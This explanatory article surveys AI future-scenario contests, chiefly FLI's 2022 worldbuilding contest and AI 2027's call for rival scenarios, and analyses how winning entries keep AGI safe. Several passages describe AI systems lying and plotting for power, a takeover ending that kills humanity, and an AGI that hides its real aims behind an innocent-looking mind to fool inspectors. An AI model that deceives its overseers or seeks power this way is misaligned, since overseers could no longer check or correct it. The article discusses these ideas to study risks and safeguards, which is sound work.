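# Contests and open calls for alternative AI future scenarios

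## What these calls ask for, and the scenario many of them answer

Several organisations have invited the public to write accounts of how advanced AI might develop, usually for prize money. The two main cases are a 2022 worldbuilding contest run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, and the prizes that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) offered in *AI 2027* for scenarios that differ from their own. Other organisers have set a premise and asked what follows from it, commissioned stories from chosen writers, or held timed sessions in person. Most of the stories concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work a person can, or superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all such work.

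A *scenario forecast* is a dated, step-by-step story of the future that its author offers as a best guess. It might include a line such as "In spring 2028 the leading company hands its research to AI systems, and by winter its rivals have followed." *Worldbuilding* means describing a fictional world in consistent detail, including how it came about, without claiming that it is likely. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, gives the example of a day in 2035 in the life of a woman with an AI husband. In *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), he told Jasmine Sun about an early workshop at which some people wrote dated timelines while others, given the same task, wrote about a character. He thinks the difference between forecasts and fiction is intent, since most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point. Style is a poor guide to the difference, because his own team had a professional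 writer make AI 2027 more entertaining without changing the predicted events.

A *rival scenario* contradicts another on at least one consequential point. For example, a story that accepts AI 2027's account of 2026 but then has AI progress stall for lack of chips is a rival to AI 2027. The *point of divergence* is the first date or event on which two scenarios disagree, in this case the start of 2027. A *crux* is a question that, if settled, would change the conclusion of at least one person in a disagreement. A possible crux is whether a company with unlimited AI researchers but no extra chips could speed up its research.

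### Three kinds of request

Some calls ask people to write what they expect. An honest answer shows the order and rough timing of the events the author expects, and what causes what, but much less about how confident the author is. Eli Lifland, another of the AI 2027 authors, told AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones supply specific hypotheses worth working through even when a particular one is unlikely.

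The date in such a story can also mislead readers about its author's forecast. AI 2027 later added a note that 2027 was its authors' modal (single most likely) year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over the following decades, the mode is 2027, but the median, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived, is the end of 2029. A story built on that mode would place AGI about two years before the forecaster's median.

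Other calls ask people to write what they hope for. The answers show what the writers value and think is possible, but very little about what they think is probable. In July 2026, for example, the AI 2027 team published a second scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which they call a recommendation and explicitly not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. That year is far from the team's own expectation, as their forecasts below show. The scenario still reflects some of their beliefs. They write that in this story superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, and they consider the plan plausible enough to aim for.

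The same caution applies to the 2022 contest. Because it required a good outcome, an entry does not show that its author expects one. A writer who puts the chance of a good outcome at 5% and one who puts it at 95% can both enter in good faith, and their entries may read much alike. A careful entry does show which obstacles its author thought had to be overcome, and which way of overcoming them seemed least far-fetched.

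The remaining request is to write what follows from a premise the organiser sets. This is close to what forecasters call a conditional question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander contrasts the ordinary question of whether the Democrats will win the next election with the conditional question of how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. An answer to a conditional question can show what a writer believes about the consequences of a premise without showing whether the writer finds the premise likely or absurd.

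Alexander also notes that people who ask conditional questions usually want to know about causes, and that the conditional and causal answers can differ. If a contest's fixed premise is that governments halt AI development next year, the entrant has to invent a reason for the halt, and the most natural reason is a disaster. The rest of the story then reflects the disaster as well as the halt, so two entrants who agree about the effects of a halt may write very different worlds because they chose different disasters.

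### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario on 3 April 2025 with the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. The first half, which Manuel (2025) reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins in mid-2025 with AI agents that bungle simple errands. By early 2026 OpenBrain's system Agent-1 is automating coding, and the company's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. China, short of chips, begins to merge its best researchers into a collective led by a company called DeepCent. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and China steals the system in February.

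During 2027, the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. Earlier systems lied to people, but later ones plot systematically to gain power over them. *Cómo sería el día en el que la IA nos mate* (Perfil, 2026), which retells the story for Argentine readers, quotes the passage describing this change. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues because it fears losing to China, and the AIs eventually kill humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it slows down, rebuilds its systems so that people can check what the systems are doing, and builds a superintelligence that remains under human control.

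The authors had no particular ending in mind when they began. They finished the race ending first, then wrote the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They say their goal was accuracy and the scenario as a whole is not a recommendation.

They also called it "one of many possible futures", and Kokotajlo told Sun that the probability of exactly this story coming true is extremely small. They indicate that the story is less certain after 2026. Up to the end of that year, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI's effect on AI research dominates, and they thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they depict. So a rival story that departs from theirs in 2027 may still fall within their stated uncertainty.

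Critics have nonetheless objected that a chain of dated events creates an illusion of certainty. Kokotajlo accepts this concern, and part of his answer is that readers who see many branching scenarios will not mistake one for a prophecy. This is the argument for asking outsiders to write more of them. Matching AI 2027 would be hard, since it took about five people more than half a year of full-time work, some 25 tabletop exercises (role-played simulations of a crisis) and comments from over 100 readers. Kokotajlo suggests that outsiders save effort by accepting most of AI 2027 and writing a new continuation from the point where they disagree.

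### What its authors expect now

Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their own dates more than once, which matters to anyone setting out to contradict them. Two of their 2026 updates forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and reported that Lifland's had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The ranges were very wide, with Lifland putting a 10% chance on arrival by June 2027 and another 10% on arrival after October 2070.

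The latest update, of 10 November 2026, was a much bigger jump. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

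Their main reason was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on that measure. In August they had judged that events overall were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

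Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much weight the jump deserves. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the METR report, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so very few people can check the central estimate. The forecasters say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that these would overturn the conclusion. Even the most aggressive of their August model forecasts gave a speed-up this large by November less than a 4% chance. Either the model was wrong or the new estimate is too high, and the forecasters have no firm view yet on what went wrong in the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the update goes in the right direction, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

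### How comparing scenarios exposes a crux

Two people can argue for hours about "fast" and "slow" AI progress without finding out what they disagree about. Putting dates on their predictions helps. Kokotajlo suggested to Sun that each person write a scenario, even a single page, and then compare the two to find where they diverge. Here is an invented pair.

| Year | Ana's timeline | Ben's timeline |
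|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AI writes nearly all the code at the leading companies | The same |
| 2028 | AI agents run most experiments, and people choose which ones | The same |
| 2029 | AI chooses experiments better than people do, and research goes five times faster | AI chooses experiments better than people do, but there are too few chips to run them, and research barely speeds up |
| 2031 | Superintelligence | AI does a third of office work, with no superintelligence in sight |

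Ana and Ben diverge in 2029. They agree about what AI can do that year, which they might not have guessed from their opposite conclusions about 2031, but they disagree about what limits research. The crux may be whether good ideas can make up for a shortage of chips.

It is only a candidate crux until somebody tests it. Ana can ask Ben whether he would accept her version of 2031 if chips turned out to be plentiful. If he says yes, they have found a crux and know what evidence to watch for. If he says no, because governments would step in anyway, then his timeline left out his real objection, which they have now found.

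Two stories can differ even when their writers agree. Ana and Ben might both think the fivefold speed-up has an even chance of happening in 2029, but each has to write one story. If Ana includes the speed-up and Ben leaves it out, readers will see a disagreement that doesn't exist. Asking both for the probability of the speed-up would show that they agree. Two writers may also predict the same events for incompatible reasons, and readers couldn't tell from the stories.

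A vision of the future that lacks dates or skips the hard steps is difficult to compare with others. This was part of Kokotajlo's complaint about *Machines of Loving Grace*, an optimistic essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The essay gives no dates and assumes that people have made the AIs safe, which is where a pessimist would expect their own account to diverge from it.

Dated predictions also let people who never wrote a scenario join the debate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares AI 2027's projections with OpenAI's figures on the length of real research tasks its AI completes. He finds that the length of tasks it completes at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implies. Much of his disagreement with the AI 2027 team seems to be about whether performance on tidy, automatically graded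 tests predicts performance on messy work inside a company. This will be hard to settle soon because the two sides rely on evidence from different companies. Naam mainly uses data from OpenAI and Google, and says Anthropic has not released data of comparable detail, while the team's November update relies most on a report about Anthropic.

Writing a scenario step by step can also raise questions that nobody had thought to dispute. The AI 2027 team ran war games while preparing the scenario, and in one of them the players had advanced AI build a lie detector that worked on humans. The United States and China could then check whether each other's leaders were cheating on a treaty, which made a treaty far easier to reach. The device also let the president test his own officials for loyalty, which set off a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said the team had not been considering the possibility.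 Two people who agree about when superintelligence will arrive could easily disagree about whether such a device is feasible.

Each of these calls therefore raises three questions. The first is who answered. Kokotajlo believes that many of the people best placed to write scenarios work at AI companies and are too busy, and that others hold back because a written forecast can embarrass them later, so a prize may draw entries mainly from people with time to spare. The second is how, and at what date, the entries differed from each other and from the account they were meant to rival. The third and hardest is what new disagreement they exposed. An entry that delays AI 2027's events by ten years repeats an old disagreement about speed, unless its author also says which step takes longer and why.

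## The Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest: rules, judging and entrants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened its worldbuilding contest on 1 January 2022. *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, its post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four aims: to get people thinking more positively about the future, find ideas for FLI's policy work and grants, meet collaborators outside its existing network, and improve how it talks about risk.

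The Future of Life Institute (FLI) complains on the contest's official page, *Worldbuilding competition*, that media depictions of the future are overwhelmingly dystopian. It hoped that detailed roadmaps to a desirable future would inspire real projects. In FLI's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre, an organiser, compared society to a parent, who has to imagine everything that could hurt a child but would be bad at the job if they imagined nothing else. Yelizarova, who managed the contest, added that good futures are harder to write than bad ones because a detailed good future needs answers to unsolved problems.

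FLI's staff also worried about the effect of their own warnings. A vivid picture of disaster can make people react to the possibility, however unlikely, and reject a technology altogether. Telling them that much can be done to reduce the risk gives them no reason to accept any risk. A convincing picture of the benefits might, but FLI thought too little work had gone into describing what a good future with AGI would contain.

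The organisers had some evidence that fiction can lead to real work. In 2019, FLI held a meeting where 40 or 50 people imagined a future world under similar ground rules. They came up with AI assistants that have a legal duty to act in their user's interest, as a doctor or lawyer does. Aguirre said this idea led to two published papers, and he doubted that he and his colleagues would have thought of it otherwise. But FLI's own people attended the meeting and could pursue the idea afterwards, which is easier than finding one in a stranger's written entry.

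### The rules

Every entry had to describe a world that met seven conditions:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing fast, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
- The US, the EU and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- The world has avoided major wars and other global disasters.
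- Life is not dystopian, and the outlook is bright.

Yelizarova defined AGI as AI at least as good as a human at every task. She said the organisers chose 2045 because most people alive today could expect to see it. Aguirre explained that they kept the rest of the world close to the present so that AI would be the one big change, and he gave a single world government as an example of what the rules excluded. He admitted there was some tension between such powerful AI and such a recognisable world. Entrants had to explain how the two fit together.

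An entry's four parts included a timeline from 2022 to 2045 and two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in a person's life in 2045. The timeline needed at least two events (such as an invention) and one data point (such as a rise in GDP) for each year. Judges would mark down a timeline covering fewer than 23 years and disqualify one covering fewer than ten, so avoiding a penalty required inventing at least 46 events and 23 data points.

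The third part had 14 questions, most with a 250-word limit for answers. They asked how the world had kept AGI safe, whether one AI system or many held most of the capability, and how countries had avoided an AI arms race. Others asked about global inequality, the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%, a new social institution, and how people find fulfilment. Two questions asked which human rights were respected more or less than in 2022, in the US and in a second country.

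The last part was an original piece of art, music, video or other non-text media, made after the contest opened. Some forum readers disliked this requirement. One was confident about the writing but expected the artwork to be embarrassing, and another planned to try prompts on an AI image generator until it produced something decent. Others defended the requirement, arguing that written fiction alone doesn't attract most people.

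FLI asked for worlds that were plausible, aspirational and consistent with the ground rules, and the four parts of each entry had to fit together. A plausible world had to be believable and free of contradictions, but it didn't have to be likely, and FLI told entrants that worldbuilding is not prediction. An aspirational world was one that people would want to live in.

The shared questions make the entries easier to compare than free-form stories would be. Two entrants who disagree about whether one AI system should dominate have to state their positions under the same heading. However, the ground rules exclude some of the biggest disputes about AI. Somebody who expects AGI to lead to superintelligence and upheaval within two years can't easily say so in an entry.

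### Prizes and judging

The launch post listed these prizes:

| Prize | Number | Amount each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Second | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Third | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Fourth | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Judges' discretion | up to 5 | up to $2,000 | up to $10,000 |

The prizes in the table add up to at most $70,000, but FLI announced $100,000, and in May the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported up to $140,000 in *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022). A bonus for teams probably explains the difference. Aguirre said that prizes grew with the size of the team and doubled for a team of five. If every prize had gone to a team of five, the total would have been $140,000. The $100,000 may have been an estimate for a mix of team sizes.

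Entries closed on 15 April. The judges took about a month to choose 20 finalists without public input, and FLI then put the finalists' worlds online for the public to read, vote and comment on. The judges were to use this feedback when they ranked the finalists. With 18 ranked prizes for 20 finalists, the feedback could mainly affect how much a finalist won, but a first prize was worth $19,000 more than a fourth.

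Aguirre and Yelizarova did not say how much weight the feedback would carry. It was also open to canvassing. Jackson Wagner, a finalist, invited forum readers to send FLI their comments in his post *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, where he also recommended four entries and called his own the best. FLI had planned to name the winners on 15 June, but Jones (2022) announced them on 1 July in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*. He told readers they could still send feedback, though it was too late to affect the prizes.

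### Who entered

FLI counted 144 teams, made up of 352 people from 44 countries. Teams averaged about 2.4 people, so many people entered alone or in pairs despite the bonus for larger teams. The phrase "hundreds of applications" in the newsletter fits the number of people better than the number of teams. About one team in seven reached the final.

Most of the available information about entrants concerns the finalists. Rebecca Rapple of Portland, Oregon, entered alone, while Conrad Whitaker, Dexter Findley and Tracey Kamande entered as a team from Nairobi. One team drew a four-page comic about its activist, left-wing utopia. Wagner praised a short story, with music, about experiencing superhumanly good AI art.

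The best documented team was a joint one from two Cambridge research centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) names its seven members: Jessica Bland, John Burden, Beba Cibralic, Lara Mani, Catherine Richards, Clarissa Rios Rojas and Henry Shevlin. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* lists five members from CSER and three from the Leverhulme Centre, with Burden belonging to both. Their interests ranged from AI risk and machine consciousness to policy and infrastructure.

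In *Imagine*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about their entry, Burden and Shevlin described how the team worked. Several members had thought of entering alone or in smaller groups before Mani, who studies how to communicate risk, brought them together. They enjoyed the early meetings so much that they wrote nothing for some time, but they had to get their ideas on paper as the deadline approached. Each member had begun with their own part of the world, and they spent the later stage making the parts fit together.

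Shevlin thought this made the result more realistic, because seven authors with different ideas produce a world with no single neat story. It also makes the entry a poor guide to what any one author believes. Burden said the members had very different views even about what desirable AI would look like. In their world, countries adopt a central AI system partly because neighbours that have it are pulling ahead, and Burden said he still wasn't sure how he felt about that part. The entry doesn't show his uncertainty, which emerged only in an interview.

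The team's entry, "Core Central" (CSER called the world "Meraki" in its notice), won one of the two second prizes. The other went to "Peace Through Prophecy", by Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley. Mako Yass of Auckland, New Zealand, won first prize with "To Light". FLI had planned eight first, second and third prizes in total, and it later made a podcast series about eight winning entries. One of them, "Hall of Mirrors", won a third prize. The series also covered the Nairobi team's "Digital Nations", "Crossing Points" and a world in which AI lets people communicate with animals, so these probably won third prizes too.

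FLI had hoped to find people outside its usual circles, and with entrants from 44 countries it presumably found some. But one second-prize team included staff of a centre for existential risk, and the other's spokesman was already debating AI risk on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### The objection to requiring a good outcome

Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027, made the main objection in the comments under the launch post. He was happy for FLI to ask for a good future, but he worried that how well things go depends partly on facts nobody can change, such as how fast AI improves and how hard it is to align (to make its goals match what people want). An entrant who has to reach a good 2045 will be tempted to assume whatever is most convenient about these facts.

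He compared this to asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID. The writers would make the virus less infectious, the masks more effective and the public more willing to obey lockdowns. A government that based its plans on such stories might impose lockdowns harsh enough to do damage but too weak to control the virus.

Kokotajlo suggested that FLI tell entrants to start with a realistic future and then show what people could do to make it a good one, however hard that would be. He also wanted the judges to mark down stories set in "easy mode". Four years later, his own team took roughly this approach in AI 2040, its recommended plan for delaying superintelligence.

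An organiser agreed that good outcomes are interesting when they come from people's choices rather than luck, and said FLI would consider changing the rules. FLI left the seven conditions unchanged but added a note on 21 January saying that the ground rules were meant to make entrants work out exactly how the world might avoid wars, catastrophes and upsets in the balance of power.

Other readers objected that the conditions contradict each other. The commenter Czynski argued that AGI able to improve itself would transform everything within months, so a world with five years of AGI and a familiar balance of power is impossible. Another commenter replied that AGI could exist for six years before the most extreme changes, based on a common definition of a "slow takeoff", in which the world economy doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. Doubling in eight years means growing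 by about 9% a year. If growth reaches 9% halfway through those eight years, and "AGI" means the AI of that moment, then four years of the slow doubling remain, followed by the two-year doubling. Czynski answered that even this much growth would cause massive political disruption.

One organiser responsible for the rules said they had aimed for a scenario that was "interesting", but "not too interesting". He pointed out that forecasters on the site Metaculus gave about a 20% chance that the takeoff would last more than 60 months. That chance is high enough that the premise isn't absurd, but the forecasters thought a faster takeoff about four times as likely. The organiser added that even superintelligence need not transform the world beyond recognition.

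The rules were also looser than they looked. Kokotajlo asked whether he could write a world in which AGI holds all the real power but leaves many decisions to the US, the EU and China because people like it that way. Wagner, who had no connection with FLI, thought this was the kind of answer the contest was looking for, and someone from FLI agreed with most of his reply. The judges seem to have been flexible too. "Core Central" came second even though it ends with the world's countries about to vote on merging into one, which is very close to the world government Aguirre had excluded.

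Wagner also defended writing about unlikely futures. A rocket company's plan to reach Mars starts as an improbable, overly specific story, but it gives people a target. He thought a story about a good outcome with a 30% chance was fair, while one with a 0.001% chance might mislead readers about the odds.

FLI defended the contest in more modest terms. Yelizarova told IEEE Spectrum that they weren't trying to push utopia and only wanted to show futures that are not dystopian, "so people have something to work toward". FLI also asked entrants which human rights had got worse, which supports her account, and stated that it did not endorse the winning ideas. These points reasonably answer anyone who thought FLI was promising paradise or making forecasts, but they don't answer Kokotajlo. FLI wanted to draw real policies from these stories, and a policy that works only if AI is easy to control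 will fail if it isn't, even if nobody called the story a prediction.

The entries partly support his view. Wagner was surprised by how gloomy many of the other entries he read were about powerful corporations and the climate, even though the rules required a happy ending. But he found that most were not gloomy about alignment, and many entrants didn't seem to realise it was a difficult problem. He admitted to some "easy mode" in his own entry, which made the adoption of new political institutions look effortless.

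The Cambridge team included researchers who study AI risk, so lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation. Their world stays safe partly through "intent analysis", a way of finding out what an AI system is trying to do before it acts. Burden said the technical details don't exist yet, and the team had more or less hoped the AI's abilities would handle the rest.

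## How the winning worlds of 2022 reach a good 2045

In *Timeline to 2045*, the blogger dw2 (2022) quotes the contest's question about safety and one entry's answer. Entrants had to explain how AGI had "at least so far remained safe and controlled". The words "so far" make the question easier, because an arrangement that lasts until 2045 counts as an answer even if it would collapse a year later. dw2 proposed a global safety project built on principles from a 2021 book. The eight winners in FLI's podcast series *Imagine A World* gave different answers, and one of them relied on the leeway that "so far" allows.

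All eight worlds have AGI by 2040, because the Future of Life Institute required it to be at least five years old in 2045. The podcast came out in September and October 2023, and at least one guest spoke after GPT-4's release that March, so the winners had about a year or more to change their minds between writing their worlds and explaining them.

### "Core Central": one system for the whole world

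The Cambridge team's AGI arrives in 2040, the last year the rules allowed. Researchers work out the general pattern of connections in the human brain, without copying any particular person's, and use it to design a new kind of system rather than a larger version of the neural networks of 2022.

The result is a single AGI with many semi-independent parts, called Cores. The main Core, Core Central, runs on the largest supercomputer ever built, which CSER places underground in an unclaimed part of Antarctica. Core Central gives tasks to regional Cores and to specialised ones for work such as health care, education and research. People mostly interact with the system through Avatars, friendly humanoid figures that serve as teachers, doctors, therapists and companions. John Burden explained in CSER's notice about the finalists that Avatars exchange information with Core Central almost constantly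 but keep more individuality than the Cores do.

The parts need some independence because signals take time to cross the planet, a delay that a very fast mind would find agonising. Burden told the Future of Life Institute that he was thinking of octopuses, whose arms hold a large part of their nervous system.

In the story, early scares with runaway AIs lead people to research control. They develop intent analysis, which has to cover the AGI's plan as well as its goal, because a goal that sounds harmless can lead to a plan anyone would forbid. Burden gave the example of an AI whose job is to remove unlicensed music from the internet. It notices that people also carry unlicensed music in their heads, and it deletes decades of songs from their memories.

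Once the AGI is running, the Preservation and Alignment Organization watches over it. About 10,000 people work there alongside parts of the AI system. If a Core begins to pursue aims of its own, Core Central would probably remove it as if it were a cancer. Burden said that the Organization can only keep a well-aligned system aligned, not align it in the first place. The Organization also seems to offer little protection against a fault in Core Central itself, since parts of the same AI help to run the Organization.

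The good outcome depends on countries choosing to join, and by 2043 every government has joined. The system looks for decisions that suit all its members, and cooperation grows almost by accident. It is unclear who controls the AGI by then. Governments chose to adopt it, but Burden described it as nudging people towards unity, sometimes through measures they dislike at first.

### "To Light": a test that frightens governments

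Mako Yass, who won first prize, thinks a training run may one day abruptly produce a system that makes its own plans and seeks power, and that people would have only one chance to control it. In "To Light", people therefore have to recognise the danger before anyone releases such a system.

They do this with a test that Yass calls "demoncatting", short for demonstrating a cataclysmic trajectory. An AI that can talk to people can also lie to them, so the testers bypass the part that talks. They find where the system stores its knowledge and decode the format. Then they insert questions in the form the system uses for its own internal queries, so that it answers without detecting that they came from outside. They might ask whether anything like a human being will be walking around a century after the system's release.

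A frightening answer leads the world's governments to form the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence, which builds a safe AGI in highly secure virtual workplaces. Virtual reality has already made cooperation easier. By 2037 the average user spends almost 90% of waking hours in it, wearing something like ordinary glasses, and can meet people from other organisations as easily as colleagues. Yass told the Future of Life Institute that he wasn't sure how an arms race could continue under these conditions. That seems optimistic, since people can keep secrets even from those they meet in person.

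The finished AGI works out what people want and hands control back to them, until AI and humanity are no longer separate. Everyone receives an equal share of humanity's future resources, and dove-shaped drones deliver a pill that prevents most diseases. All of this depends on the test producing a clear warning and governments believing it.

Yass knows the test can go wrong in both directions. An AI that expects an inspection might build an innocent-looking outer mind for the testers to read and hide its real aims elsewhere. A frightening answer may also be a false alarm. If people had chosen to move their minds into sturdier artificial bodies, an AI that counted human bodies would report a collapse in the population. He replies that the test only has to work some of the time. One clear confession would be enough to bring the alliance together, which could then do the slower work of making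 an AGI safe.

### "Hall of Mirrors": AGI in quarantine

Michael Vassar, a former president of the AI safety organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was the main author of "Hall of Mirrors". Bryce Hidysmith wrote the stories and music, and Matija Franklin helped with the editing. Their world has only one AGI, Siren, which the AI company DeepMind keeps under heavy quarantine. DeepMind screens even the people who listen to Siren's music, and monitors them afterwards. Siren has also written books on a few carefully chosen topics. Vassar told the Future of Life Institute that giving Siren more than the tiniest influence would end the world almost immediately.

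Narrow AI does everything else. Vassar uses the term broadly enough to include descendants of ChatGPT that perform almost as well as leading experts on most of the tasks that society measures and grades. In theory these tools could replace all white-collar workers, but only Siren could do important original mathematics or contribute anything to physics. Most people can't tell such tools from an AGI, which is partly why almost nobody outside DeepMind funds or works on AGI. High computing costs, political quarrels and a shortage of experts slow the research further.

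The society around Siren is in poor shape. The dollar collapses in the 2030s, AI-driven media divide people into separate realities, and kidnapping rings keep some of the best records of who is rich. Vassar imagines hundreds of millions of people trapped in pornographic worlds and more or less mind-controlled by AI. Even so, travel is cheap, energy is nearly free, and most people get better medicine and therapy than in 2022.

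The good outcome depends on Siren staying in quarantine and on nobody else building an AGI. Vassar said the world would eventually need a more permanent solution, but the contest only covered the years up to 2045.

### The other five worlds

"Peace Through Prophecy" begins with political reform. Governments adopt prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, and liquid democracy, in which voters can lend their vote to someone they trust. In Wagner's summary, these reforms spread because countries compete for faster growth and because each reform makes the next one easier to pass. The improved governments then recognise the danger of misaligned AI and agree on a plan for building superintelligence safely, partly because no country can be sure it would win an AI race. The scenario depends on the reforms coming before AGI.

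In "Digital Nations", progress with current methods stalls, and researchers build AGI as "digital persons" modelled on the brain. People raise them in digital nurseries instead of training them on data, and some go on to found online nations that humans can join. Control is spread over many minds. "Digital Nations" avoids runaway self-improvement by suggesting that these minds might dislike improving themselves, or might be unable to think faster than a fixed speed. These limits are convenient assumptions, because a single digital person without them could undo the arrangement.

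The most advanced AGIs in "Crossing Points" are large, expensive and heavily regulated. People consult them as oracles in set places, and most of the public rarely deals with them. "Crossing Points" focuses more on who designs AI than on who wins a race, and a good future in its world depends on designers listening to people they usually overlook. The Future of Life Institute's episode notes list it as a second-place entry, but there were only two second prizes and two other entries won them.

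In "AI for the People", committees of randomly selected citizens make the laws. The turning point is an AI breakthrough that lets people communicate with other animals and makes them reconsider humanity's place in the world. In "Computing Counsel", AI advisers help people make better decisions, while advertisers fight an escalating battle against tools that filter out ads. Companies in this world try to take their competitors' wealth and pass it on to their own customers. FLI introduced both worlds by describing how AI changes society, without mentioning how anyone had made it safe. Both teams had to explain that in their entries, but FLI evidently found other parts more striking.

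### Where the worlds break the path to catastrophe

Takeover stories, such as the race ending of AI 2027, tend to follow a similar path. Companies or countries race to build AGI, and it acquires aims that its makers didn't intend. The AGI hides these aims, people give it power, and by the time they notice the problem, they can no longer do anything about it. Reliably preventing any one of these steps is enough for a good ending.

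| Step towards catastrophe | Core Central | To Light | Hall of Mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals race to build AGI | Mostly passed over | The global alliance blocks it | Lack of money and interest blocks it |
| The AGI acquires harmful aims | Passed over | Passed over, as the alliance simply succeeds | Not blocked |
| It hides those aims | Intent analysis blocks it | Demoncatting blocks it, when the test works | Not blocked |
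| It gains power | Not blocked, as every government adopts it | Not blocked, but it hands control back | Quarantine blocks it |
| People can't undo the mistake | Partly blocked, as the system can remove a faulty Core | Passed over | Put off until after 2045 |

Most of the Cambridge team's safeguards take effect after the AGI exists, and the team largely assumed that it would start with good aims. If those aims were slightly wrong, the rest of the story would help the AGI pursue them. By 2043 it would be helping to run every government, with plentiful data about the population and the power to delete any part of itself that disagreed. A takeover story could use almost the same timeline, and people living in that world might not notice the difference until it was too late. Intent analysis is therefore the only real safeguard against a takeover, and the team left its details open.

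"To Light" deals with the race much more thoroughly. Frightened governments stop competing, which gives researchers time, but Yass still needs the alliance to solve a technical problem that nobody in 2022 knew how to solve.

Vassar accepts nearly all of the takeover story. In his scenario, AGI is extremely dangerous, nobody has made it safe, and nobody can prove what its goals are. He relies on keeping it away from power, which works only while one careful company has the only AGI. "Crossing Points" also limits contact between AGI and the public, but through regulation.

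None of the three teams wrote a world in which humans defeat a hostile AGI in a war. Yass said that this popular plot is misleading, because a superintelligent AI would probably use something like disease, and people would have lost long before they could raise an army. He worried less about a malicious AI than about an indifferent one that turns the human habitat into something else, as people have done to the habitats of other species.

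### What the authors believed

The entries reveal little about what their authors expected. Vassar, the bluntest about this, called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop even as fast as it does in "Hall of Mirrors" and for people to handle it well enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. His best guess was that AGI will take much longer, and that humanity will survive for that reason. His hopes rest on this delay, though the entry alone might suggest that he trusts quarantine. He does think that a good future with AGI requires very strong protections.

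He also thought it more than 70% likely, and perhaps more than 80%, that the system he described would fall apart well before reaching the state in his story. That leaves a chance of up to 30% that it holds together, which is far more than a fraction of a percent. The larger figure is probably about the social order lasting, and the smaller one about surviving an AGI that arrives too soon.

Vassar also said he tried to avoid relying on anything less than about 10% likely. This is a reasonable rule for a single assumption, but a story contains many. Three independent assumptions with a 10% chance each have only a 0.1% chance of all being true.

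Vassar's entry is, in at least one respect, less strange than his own view of the future. He had wanted to include an American election in 2032 in which open fraud makes a comedian president. He thought something like it could realistically happen, but he left it out because Franklin found it too political.

Yass wasn't predicting his global alliance either. He said it would be very difficult to build and that the world probably couldn't do it yet. He entered the contest because he had heard people say its rules were impossible to satisfy and saw flaws in their argument. Before the contest, he had seen no solution to the rivalry between countries and was left hoping that companies would do the right thing. The prize led him to think of a potential solution, though he didn't guarantee it would work. This is good evidence that such a contest can change what an entrant thinks is possible.

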